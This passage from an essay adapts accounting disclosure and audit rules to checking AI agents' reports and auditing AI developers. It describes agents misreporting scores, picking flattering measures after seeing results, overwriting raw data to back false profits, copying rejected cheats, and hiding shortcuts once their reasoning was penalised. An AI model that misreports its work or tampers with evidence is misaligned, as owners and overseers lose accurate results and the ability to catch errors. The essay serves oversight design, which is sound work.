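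*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports similar results for forecasts. On 568 questions, the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini were correlated at 0.74 to 0.82, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. Some correlation is unavoidable, because a surprising event makes every forecaster wrong in the same direction. The human figures come from other research, but the gap is large.

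Adding more checkers and taking a vote may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, compared with 90.5 percent for the best single model. At least one of the 15 was right on 98.4 percent, so a company that sent every disagreement to a person could catch most of the errors that a vote would miss. That person's workload would depend on how often the models disagree, and copies of a single model would probably disagree too rarely for the method to help much.

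## Disclosure and audit rules that could carry over to agents

An AI checker, like a human one, can give in or repeat the agent's mistakes. Accounting regulators have dealt with unreliable auditors for decades, mostly through rules on what a company must disclose and who may check it. Most of these rules could plausibly be adapted for agents, but few researchers have tested them that way, so the evidence comes mainly from companies.

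### Small errors that hide a missed target

In 1999, the SEC's staff published Staff Accounting Bulletin 99, its guidance on materiality. Many companies and auditors had been treating any error below 5 percent as too small to matter. The bulletin allows the 5 percent test as a first step, but a smaller error can still be material if it turns a loss into a profit, hides a failure to meet analysts' forecasts or increases managers' pay. The lamp firm's $1,500 is less than 2 percent of its sales, but it could still be material because it turns a loss into a profit.

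The bulletin has not stopped auditors from letting such errors stand. Choudhary and colleagues studied audit records from after 1999 and still found a link between waived adjustments and incentives to meet earnings targets.

The agent in the earlier example must build a program that sorts customers' emails with at least 90 percent accuracy. On a test of 1,000 emails, the program sorts 898 correctly, or 89.8 percent, and the agent reports 90.2 percent. The error is four emails, less than half a percent of the true figure, but by the bulletin's reasoning it is material because it leads the owner to accept a program that failed the test. The same error would not have changed the owner's decision if the agent had reported 95.2 percent instead of 94.8.

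The program got 898 of the 1,000 emails right (89.8 percent), but the agent reported 902 (90.2 percent). The test can't show which of two programs with these scores is better, because chance alone typically moves the score on a sample this size by about one percentage point. That is a good argument against a strict cutoff, but it doesn't excuse misreporting the result.

A checker can apply this rule only if it knows the target. An error of four emails in 1,000 looks trivial to a checker that doesn't know the target is 90 percent. The target may also be set by someone else, such as a customer who buys only programs that score at least 89.9 percent, so the checker may not know about it. A developer would therefore do better to require agents to correct every known error in a count, however small, and to apply judgments of materiality only to estimates.

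### Reconciling a favoured measure to a standard one

Companies often publish an "adjusted" profit that leaves out costs they consider unusual. Since 2003, the SEC's Regulation G has required them to show the closest standard measure beside it and explain the difference. If the lamp firm published a "profit before bad debts" of $2,000, it would also have to show the $3,000 of expected bad debts and the $1,000 loss.

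The rule seems to have helped. Kalin Kolev, Carol Marquardt and Sarah McVay (2008) found that after the SEC began to scrutinise adjusted profits, the costs that companies left out were less likely to recur, as should be true of unusual costs. But some companies apparently began to get around part of the rule by labelling ordinary costs as one-off items, which they could still leave out.

An agent can choose a flattering measure too. Suppose the email agent reports 93 percent accuracy "on clear emails". A reconciliation would look like this:

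| | Emails | Sorted correctly | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails the agent called clear | 960 | 893 | 93.0% |
| Emails it left out as ambiguous | 40 | 5 | 12.5% |
| **All emails** | **1,000** | **898** | **89.8%** |

The 93 percent figure is accurate, and some emails may really be ambiguous. But the agent got nearly all of the excluded emails wrong, which suggests that it chose them after seeing the results. The owner could prevent this by deciding before the test what counts as ambiguous.

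Reconciliation needs a standard measure. Many agent tasks have none, so the owner has to define one in advance, such as accuracy on all emails or profit after revaluing stock. In the simulated coffee trade, a reconciliation from profit to cash would have shown that a swap recorded as an $11,993 profit brought in no money.

### Restating past results

When a listed company finds a material error in its published accounts, it must correct them and warn investors not to rely on the old ones. Under rules that took effect in 2023, it must also recover bonuses that executives earned on the false figures, even if they did nothing wrong.

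Restatements tell investors the truth late, and Kedia and colleagues' results suggest that they do little to deter other companies unless punishment follows.

Restating results could take less work and be more thorough for agents than for companies. If a developer discovers that an agent has been looking up answers, it can search the logs of earlier tasks for the same trick, recalculate the affected scores and tell everyone who received them. This works only if someone kept the original programs and outputs where the agent couldn't change them.

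A correct result can also become outdated. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that audit conclusions about AI systems should expire when their assumptions stop holding, for example when a developer changes the model or gives it new tools. A restatement should specify whether the original result was false or has become outdated, because readers cannot tell from the word "withdrawn" alone.

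An agent has no bonus to take back. If a false score was used to reward the agent in training, correcting the score does not undo what the agent learned, and the developer would have to retrain the model or return to an earlier version. Publishing the trick is also risky, because some agents in Vaid's experiments copied cheats that a reviewer had rejected. Developers should therefore keep the details out of any record that other agents read.

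### A named person who certifies the report

Under Sarbanes-Oxley, a listed company's chief executive and chief financial officer must personally certify its financial reports. An executive who knowingly certifies a false report can go to prison for up to ten years, or up to twenty if the violation is wilful.

The Act introduced certification together with other rules, so the effect of certification alone on executives is hard to measure. The evidence for auditors' signatures is more direct. Brundage and colleagues cite research finding that audits improve when the lead auditor has to sign the findings.

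A company could require a named employee to certify each important report by an agent. This might help, because people in Köbis and colleagues' die-roll experiments were far more honest when they reported the number themselves than when they set a goal for a machine. Certifying the report would involve the employee directly in reporting the number. The certification should describe what the employee did, such as "I compared the score with the saved test output", because it is easy to promise that a report is accurate without checking it.

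The main difficulty with having a manager sign off on agents' reports is volume. If agents write 400 reports a month and each takes 15 minutes to check, one person would need 100 hours a month to check them all. A manager who signs them without reading them takes on the blame for errors but adds no protection against them. For routine reports, the manager could instead certify the system of checks, much as executives vouch for their company's financial controls.

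### Targets and failed attempts

American listed companies generally have to describe the performance goals behind their top executives' pay, although they can withhold a goal if publishing it would help competitors. These disclosures are one reason researchers can study how reported results bunch around bonus goals. Companies don't have to publish the estimates they considered and rejected, so a reader who sees a 5 percent estimate for bad debts won't know whether the manager first tried 10 percent.

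Scientists have gone further with pre-registration, recording the question, the measure and the standard for success before seeing any results. Brundage and colleagues recommend pre-registration for audits of AI systems. *PREP-Eval v1.0*, a protocol for AI evaluations, uses it partly so that readers can see whether the analysis led the evaluators to revise their goals. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), similarly advises evaluators to state what they are testing for and in what context.

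An agent's report should state the target, whether the agent knew it, and how many attempts the agent made. The number of attempts matters because reporting only the best score is misleading, even if the agent measured it honestly. Suppose the email agent builds many programs, each of which would sort 88 percent of emails correctly in the long run, and tests each one on a fresh sample of 1,000. A single program has roughly a 3 percent chance of scoring 90 percent or more by luck. The chance that at least one program does so is over 40 percent with 20 programs and about 75 percent with 50. A score of 90.1 percent is therefore much weaker evidence if it is the best of 50 than if the agent tested only one program.

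A little direct evidence suggests that targets can make agents' reports clearer. Frochte and Schmidt's agents described poor results more accurately when they knew the pass mark. But Cao and colleagues found that stating the purpose of a score biased the score. It is therefore safer to disclose the target to the reader than to the agent, and an owner who can measure the result independently may not need to tell the agent.

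The count of attempts should come from the logs, because an agent under pressure to look efficient has a reason to leave some out. Someone must still decide what counts as an attempt. An agent that changes one line of a program 50 times has had 50 chances to stop at a lucky score, even though the tries were not independent.

### How often to report

American companies have had to report quarterly since 1970, and critics say this encourages managers to chase short-term targets. In 2026, the SEC proposed letting companies report twice a year instead. Persson (2026), in *The SEC tried semiannual reporting before; here's why it went back*, notes that the agency has used twice-yearly reports before and warns that more choice could make companies' reports less standardised.

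The Investment Adviser Association, the CFP Board and the CFA Institute also object, arguing that the change would widen information gaps and raise costs for advisers and their clients (Almazora, 2026, *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*). The Keep It Quarterly campaign counts more than 200,000 public comments, 99 percent of them opposed (*200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'*, 2026). People who write to the SEC are not a random sample of investors, so the count is better evidence of organised opposition than of what the change would do.

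The rule was still a proposal on November 24, 2026, when Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) presented objections from four professors, including Catherine Schrand, co-author of *Earnings Quality*. They argue that the SEC overstates the benefits of less frequent reporting and understates its harms.

Quarterly reporting ties how often a company reports its results to how often it is judged on them, but an agent's owner can set the two separately. If an agent fills 20, 30, 26 and 24 orders in four weeks, it misses a weekly target of 25 twice and has two reasons to misreport, but it meets a monthly target of 100. The owner can judge the agent once a month and still ask for the figures every week or read them directly from the logs. Agents can produce reports with almost no effort, so owners have little reason to ask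 for fewer reports when they set fewer targets.

### When a weak rule is worse than no rule

*Financial Reporting Regulation in the Laboratory*, an experiment published in *Management Science*, suggests that a company could make reporting worse by adopting only a mild version of these rules. The researchers tested limits on how far participants could manage earnings, and the possibility of an audit. Both a tight limit and the possibility of an audit made earnings reports more informative and market prices more accurate, but a weak limit made reports less informative and prices less accurate.

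Of the two successful rules, audits did more for overall welfare because they suppressed manipulation, while limits led participants to spend too much on actions meant to signal that their company was a good one.

The threshold model gives one reason a loose limit could backfire. Suppose an owner tells agents that a reported score may differ from the true one by up to two percentage points. Any agent with a true score between 88 and 90 percent can then report 90 within the rules. Some agents that would have reported their true scores may treat the allowance as permission to report 90, and readers may trust the reports more because a rule exists. With a tolerance of a tenth of a point, only agents with true scores of at least 89.9 percent could report 90 within the rules.

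That explanation is only a possibility, and the experiment studied people in a simplified market. AI agents may react differently to a limit. The audit warning that ended the inflated trades in CoffeeBench was only one sentence long, but it was strong because it specified that an auditor would review every transaction. A vague line about "appropriate oversight" might have much less effect, which experimenters could easily test.

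### One agent's report and a developer's safety claims

People use the phrase "AI audit" for two quite different jobs.

| | One agent's report | A developer's safety claims |
|---|---|---|
| Typical claim | "The program is 90.2 percent accurate" | "Our safeguards keep the risk of misuse low" |
| Who makes it | The agent, to the company using it | The developer, to the public |
| Main evidence | Logs, saved files, test data | Models, training records, internal documents, staff |
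| Who relies on it | The agent's owner and customers | Users, investors, insurers, governments |
| Length of a check | Minutes or hours | Weeks to years |

Passing an audit of a developer's safety claims is weak evidence that its agent reports accurately, because an honest developer can still sell an agent that misreports the sales it makes. Passing an audit of the agent's reports is also weak evidence about the developer, which can still exaggerate how safe the agent is.

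Most proposals concern developers. Brundage and colleagues explicitly exclude companies that only use AI systems built by others. Brundage, formerly OpenAI's policy chief, launched a nonprofit institute, AVERI, alongside the paper, according to Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026). Several co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would presumably get more work if developers adopted the plan.

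The paper sets out four levels of assurance, so that readers know how much an audit can tell them.

| Level | Length | What the auditor gets | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Use of several model versions, some internal information | Early pilots done |
| 2, moderate | Months | Internal safety documents, samples of training logs, interviews across the company | Expected by mid-2026 |
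| 3, high | Years | Full access to models and authority to examine any concern | Not yet feasible |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Enough to detect active attempts to deceive | Not yet feasible |

Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all leading developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report among the first level 1 audits.

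The two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch deliberate deception. This gap is serious under target pressure, because a developer that has promised investors a release date has a reason to present a borderline safety result as a pass, much as a manager has a reason to present borderline earnings as meeting a target. The audits now available also depend heavily on what the developer chooses to show.

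An accurate audit of one system can also give a misleading picture of the company, because the developer may run a riskier model internally or change the audited one a week later. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to examine the whole company, including its computing hardware and how its managers make decisions.

Evaluation organisations have begun to agree on minimum terms. The AI Evaluator Forum, founded in December 2025 by METR, RAND, AVERI and five others, published a standard called AEF-1. According to Brundage and colleagues, it says that payment must not depend on an evaluation's results, and that evaluators must be free to choose their own methods and must disclose conflicts of interest, including financial dependence on the developer. Evaluators should also say who they are, what they examined, and how the developer limited their access or publications. Readers of past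 evaluations would have learned a good deal from these disclosures, since some evaluations didn't name the evaluator. But disclosing that a developer pays most of an evaluator's bills doesn't stop the payments from influencing the evaluator.

### Who chooses and pays the auditor

The Gujarat experiment is the best evidence for not letting audited parties choose or pay their own auditors, although nobody knows how much of the improvement came from those two changes alone.

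Brundage and colleagues think that separating the fee from the result is not enough in audits of developers, because an auditor may still expect a favourable report to bring more work or continued access to models. They list insurers, regulators, business customers and an industry-wide levy as other possible payers. Insurers look promising because they lose money if they underestimate a risk. They don't choose between these options, and they ask for progress by the end of 2026.

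Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes a common fund, started by the founding members of the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers. Pooling the money would make it harder for one developer to punish a critical assessor. But the industry would still supply the money, so assessors might hesitate to publish a finding that embarrasses every contributor. Their independence would also depend heavily on who assigns the assessments.

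When a company checks its own agents, the owner often wants accurate figures, and the conflict of interest is inside the company. A sales team whose bonus depends on an agent's figures should not choose the model that checks them or write that model's instructions. The owner could give that job to internal auditors and have the checker for each report selected at random. The checker should also be given the evidence but not the number the team wants, since a superior's unsupported objection was enough to sway many models in Wang's experiment. Random selection does little about shared errors, which are common even among models from different developers.

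### Surprise re-checks against raw logs

Auditors already make some checks by surprise, such as stock counts. There is tentative evidence from Gujarat that re-checking auditors' work made them more accurate.

Agents suit this method well because a checker can compare a report with the log of what the agent did. Suppose agents write 400 reports in a month and a company re-checks a random sample. If each re-check always detects a false report, these are the chances of finding at least one:

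| False reports among the 400 | 20 re-checks | 60 re-checks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 (5%) | 65% | 96% |
| 4 (1%) | 19% | 48% |

A small sample usually reveals a common habit but can easily miss a rare one. The company should therefore re-check more of the reports that involve large sums or land just above a target, and keep some checks random so that an agent can't learn which reports will go unchecked.

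The logs must be stored where the agent cannot change them. Some agents in Lu and colleagues' experiment overwrote the company's raw data, so a checker who relied on those files would have confirmed the false profits.

An honest agent can also fail a re-check. Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* explains that an AI system can give different outputs for the same input, so a single test can't establish how it behaves. If the email program relies on an AI model, a second test might give 89.5 percent even though the first really gave 90.1. The checker should first compare the report with the saved output of the original test to see whether the agent reported it truthfully, then repeat the test several times to see how good the program is.

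Developers can make re-checks less reliable by preparing for them. Brundage and colleagues propose test environments that the audited company cannot observe, and a commitment not to train on the auditors' questions without permission. They also suggest adding marked items to the tests so that it is possible to check later whether a model was trained on them. Penalizing an agent during training for behavior found in its logs is also risky. In Google's accidental experiment, the model took more shortcuts that it didn't mention after a penalty was applied to its written reasoning.

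A re-check can show whether 898 emails were sorted correctly, but it can't confirm an estimate, such as that 5 percent of the lamp firm's customers will fail to pay. For estimates, an auditor may at least be able to see from the log that the agent tried 10 percent first and changed it to 5 after calculating the profit.

### Limits on other business

Researchers never agreed that consulting had made auditors more lenient, so the case for the Sarbanes-Oxley ban on auditors selling certain services to their audit clients rests partly on common sense and partly on public confidence.

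Brundage and colleagues want similar limits for auditors of AI developers. Audit firms would keep consulting separate from auditing and avoid depending on any one client, lead auditors would own no shares in the developer, and people moving between an audit firm and a developer would wait before starting the new role. In other fields, a client often counts as too important once it supplies 10 or 15 percent of a firm's fees. If all its clients paid the same, an audit firm would need at least seven to keep each below 15 percent, and at least eleven to keep each below 10. There may not be that many leading developers willing to hire it, so Brundage and colleagues suggest that the threshold may have to be higher, or that auditors should also take other kinds of work.

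Share ownership is difficult for a similar reason. Many of the people who understand these models best used to work for the developers and still own shares in them, which they may be unable to sell quickly if the company is private. Under the paper's proposal, these people could work as specialists on part of an audit if they disclosed their shares, but they could not lead it. A firm could get around this by naming an independent leader and leaving the real work to the specialist.

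The equivalent for a single agent is a vendor that sells both the agent and the tool that monitors it. If the tool finds too many false reports, the vendor may lose the sale of the agent, which is the larger of the two. A company can reduce this conflict of interest by buying the agent and the tool from separate vendors, or by running its own tests of the tool.

### Inspecting the auditors

The PCAOB inspects the largest auditors of US-listed companies every year and most others at least every three years. Phillip Lamoreaux (2016) studied foreign auditors of US-listed companies, comparing those in countries that allowed the inspections with those in countries that blocked them. Auditors who could face an inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more weaknesses in their clients' controls, and their clients managed earnings less. Countries that allow inspections may differ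 in other ways, but the result fits the evidence from China and Gujarat that auditors do better work when someone else may check it.

Brundage and colleagues propose a similar body for AI, a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" whose standards a government would approve. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and it might ask a second auditor to repeat an audit with the same access as the first. Several governments would appoint its board to make it harder for any one government or the industry to control it.

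Some of the changes under way at the PCAOB reduce outside scrutiny. The board proposed dropping several quality-control rules it had adopted in 2024, including one that would have made the largest audit firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). The SEC approved amendments to the quality-control standard on November 2, 2026, and the standard takes effect on December 15 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). In August, the board announced plans to close its Office of the Investor Advocate as part of a wider restructuring (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*).

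Other changes could point the other way. *PCAOB updates agenda after comment period* (Hagy, 2026) reports that the board revised its agenda after inviting public comments on it for the first time. *PCAOB Creates Five Units Within Enforcement Division* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that in November the board divided its enforcement staff into five specialist units, one of them called "super intelligence", but these are too new to judge. An inspector for AI auditors would face the same political pressures, so its designers should not assume that its rules will stay strict.

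Inspecting an AI checker is much easier than inspecting a human auditor. A company can slip 50 invented totals and 50 biased estimates among the real reports and count how many the checker catches. If it catches 48 of the totals but only 10 of the estimates, the company knows it still needs people to check estimates. It should invent new false reports for each test, because the developer may otherwise end up training the checker to recognise the old ones.

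### What the law requires

No law in the European Union, California or New York requires an outside audit of an agent's ordinary business reports. If a listed company includes an agent's figures in its accounts, the usual accounting and audit rules apply to them, because those rules cover the accounts regardless of who or what prepared them.

The EU's AI Act regulates systems according to their use. For high-risk uses, such as hiring or deciding who gets a loan, providers must keep technical documents and logs, manage risks and complete a "conformity assessment" before selling the system (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025, *Can AI be Auditable?*). For most of the uses on the Act's list, including loans, providers assess their own systems, although Fortune describes the assessment as external. In certain cases, mainly involving biometric systems, an outside organisation approved by an EU country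 carries out the assessment. These duties were originally due to apply from August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in late 2025 to delay them.

The EU has a Code of Practice for the most capable general models. Signing is voluntary, but regulators presume that a developer who follows the code complies with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must arrange independent external evaluations if they can find qualified evaluators, and must give those evaluators free access. Brundage and colleagues report that most leading developers had signed by January 2026, but that Meta and the Chinese developers had not.

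California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, including how they use outside assessors, and to disclose how much those assessors were involved before a new model's release. It also forbids materially false statements about those risks. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and effective January 2027, similarly requires published safety plans and prompt reports of serious incidents. Both laws are closer to disclosure rules than audit rules, because they penalize lying but don't require developers to hire an auditor or provide for regular checks on whether the disclosures are true.

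Developers have kept their own commitments flexible too. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025) describes outside assessments as a way to confirm safety claims or add expertise "where appropriate", which leaves developers to decide when to use them.

### Cost, secrecy and too few auditors

Small companies may decide not to launch a product if they must pay for an audit first. Brundage and colleagues accept that audits will always cost something, but answer that lighter audits are enough where a mistake would do little harm. Auditing one agent's reports mostly takes the time needed to check a sample, and an owner who doesn't have that time can still save the logs and look at them if something seems wrong. A thorough audit of a developer is expensive, and a developer that pays for one voluntarily puts itself at a disadvantage against rivals that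 don't, which is an argument for requiring audits of all developers.

Developers also have good reasons for secrecy, since their models are valuable and a detailed description of a safety test could help someone build a weapon. Auditors in other fields handle sensitive material by working at the client's offices, on monitored computers and under confidentiality agreements. The public can then read a summary that the auditor has confirmed is fair. This protects secrets reasonably well, but readers can't inspect the evidence, so they have to trust the auditor more, which makes the rules on independence more important.

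The shortage of auditors is harder to fix. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations employ only a few hundred people full-time to evaluate the safety of leading AI models. They suggest training university researchers and letting specialists work under a lead auditor. If a law required thorough audits before enough people could do them, audit firms would be tempted to sell quick ones. AI checkers could do much of the routine work, although their shared errors would remain a problem.

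Auditors might also refuse the riskiest clients, because a lawsuit could cost them far more than the fee. The paper proposes legal protection for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice. This protection would have to be narrow, since auditors who can't be sued at all would lose one of their main reasons to resist a client.

Accounting history gives the most support to the objection that audits become box-ticking. Verma and colleagues quote the accounting scholar Michael Power, who called auditing "an active process of making things auditable." Companies produce the documents that auditors ask for, and those documents may have little to do with the risk. Gujarat's formal safeguards, for example, did not stop auditors from inventing readings. Brundage and colleagues reply that standards should fix the goal of an audit and leave auditors free to choose and change their methods.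 But if that freedom makes the standards vague, clients can shop for a lenient auditor.

A better protection is to judge auditors by the errors they find. Re-checking auditors' work made this possible in Gujarat, and planting false reports could make it possible for AI checkers. Audits of safety claims about rare disasters are much harder to judge, because a bad audit and a good one may look the same for years.
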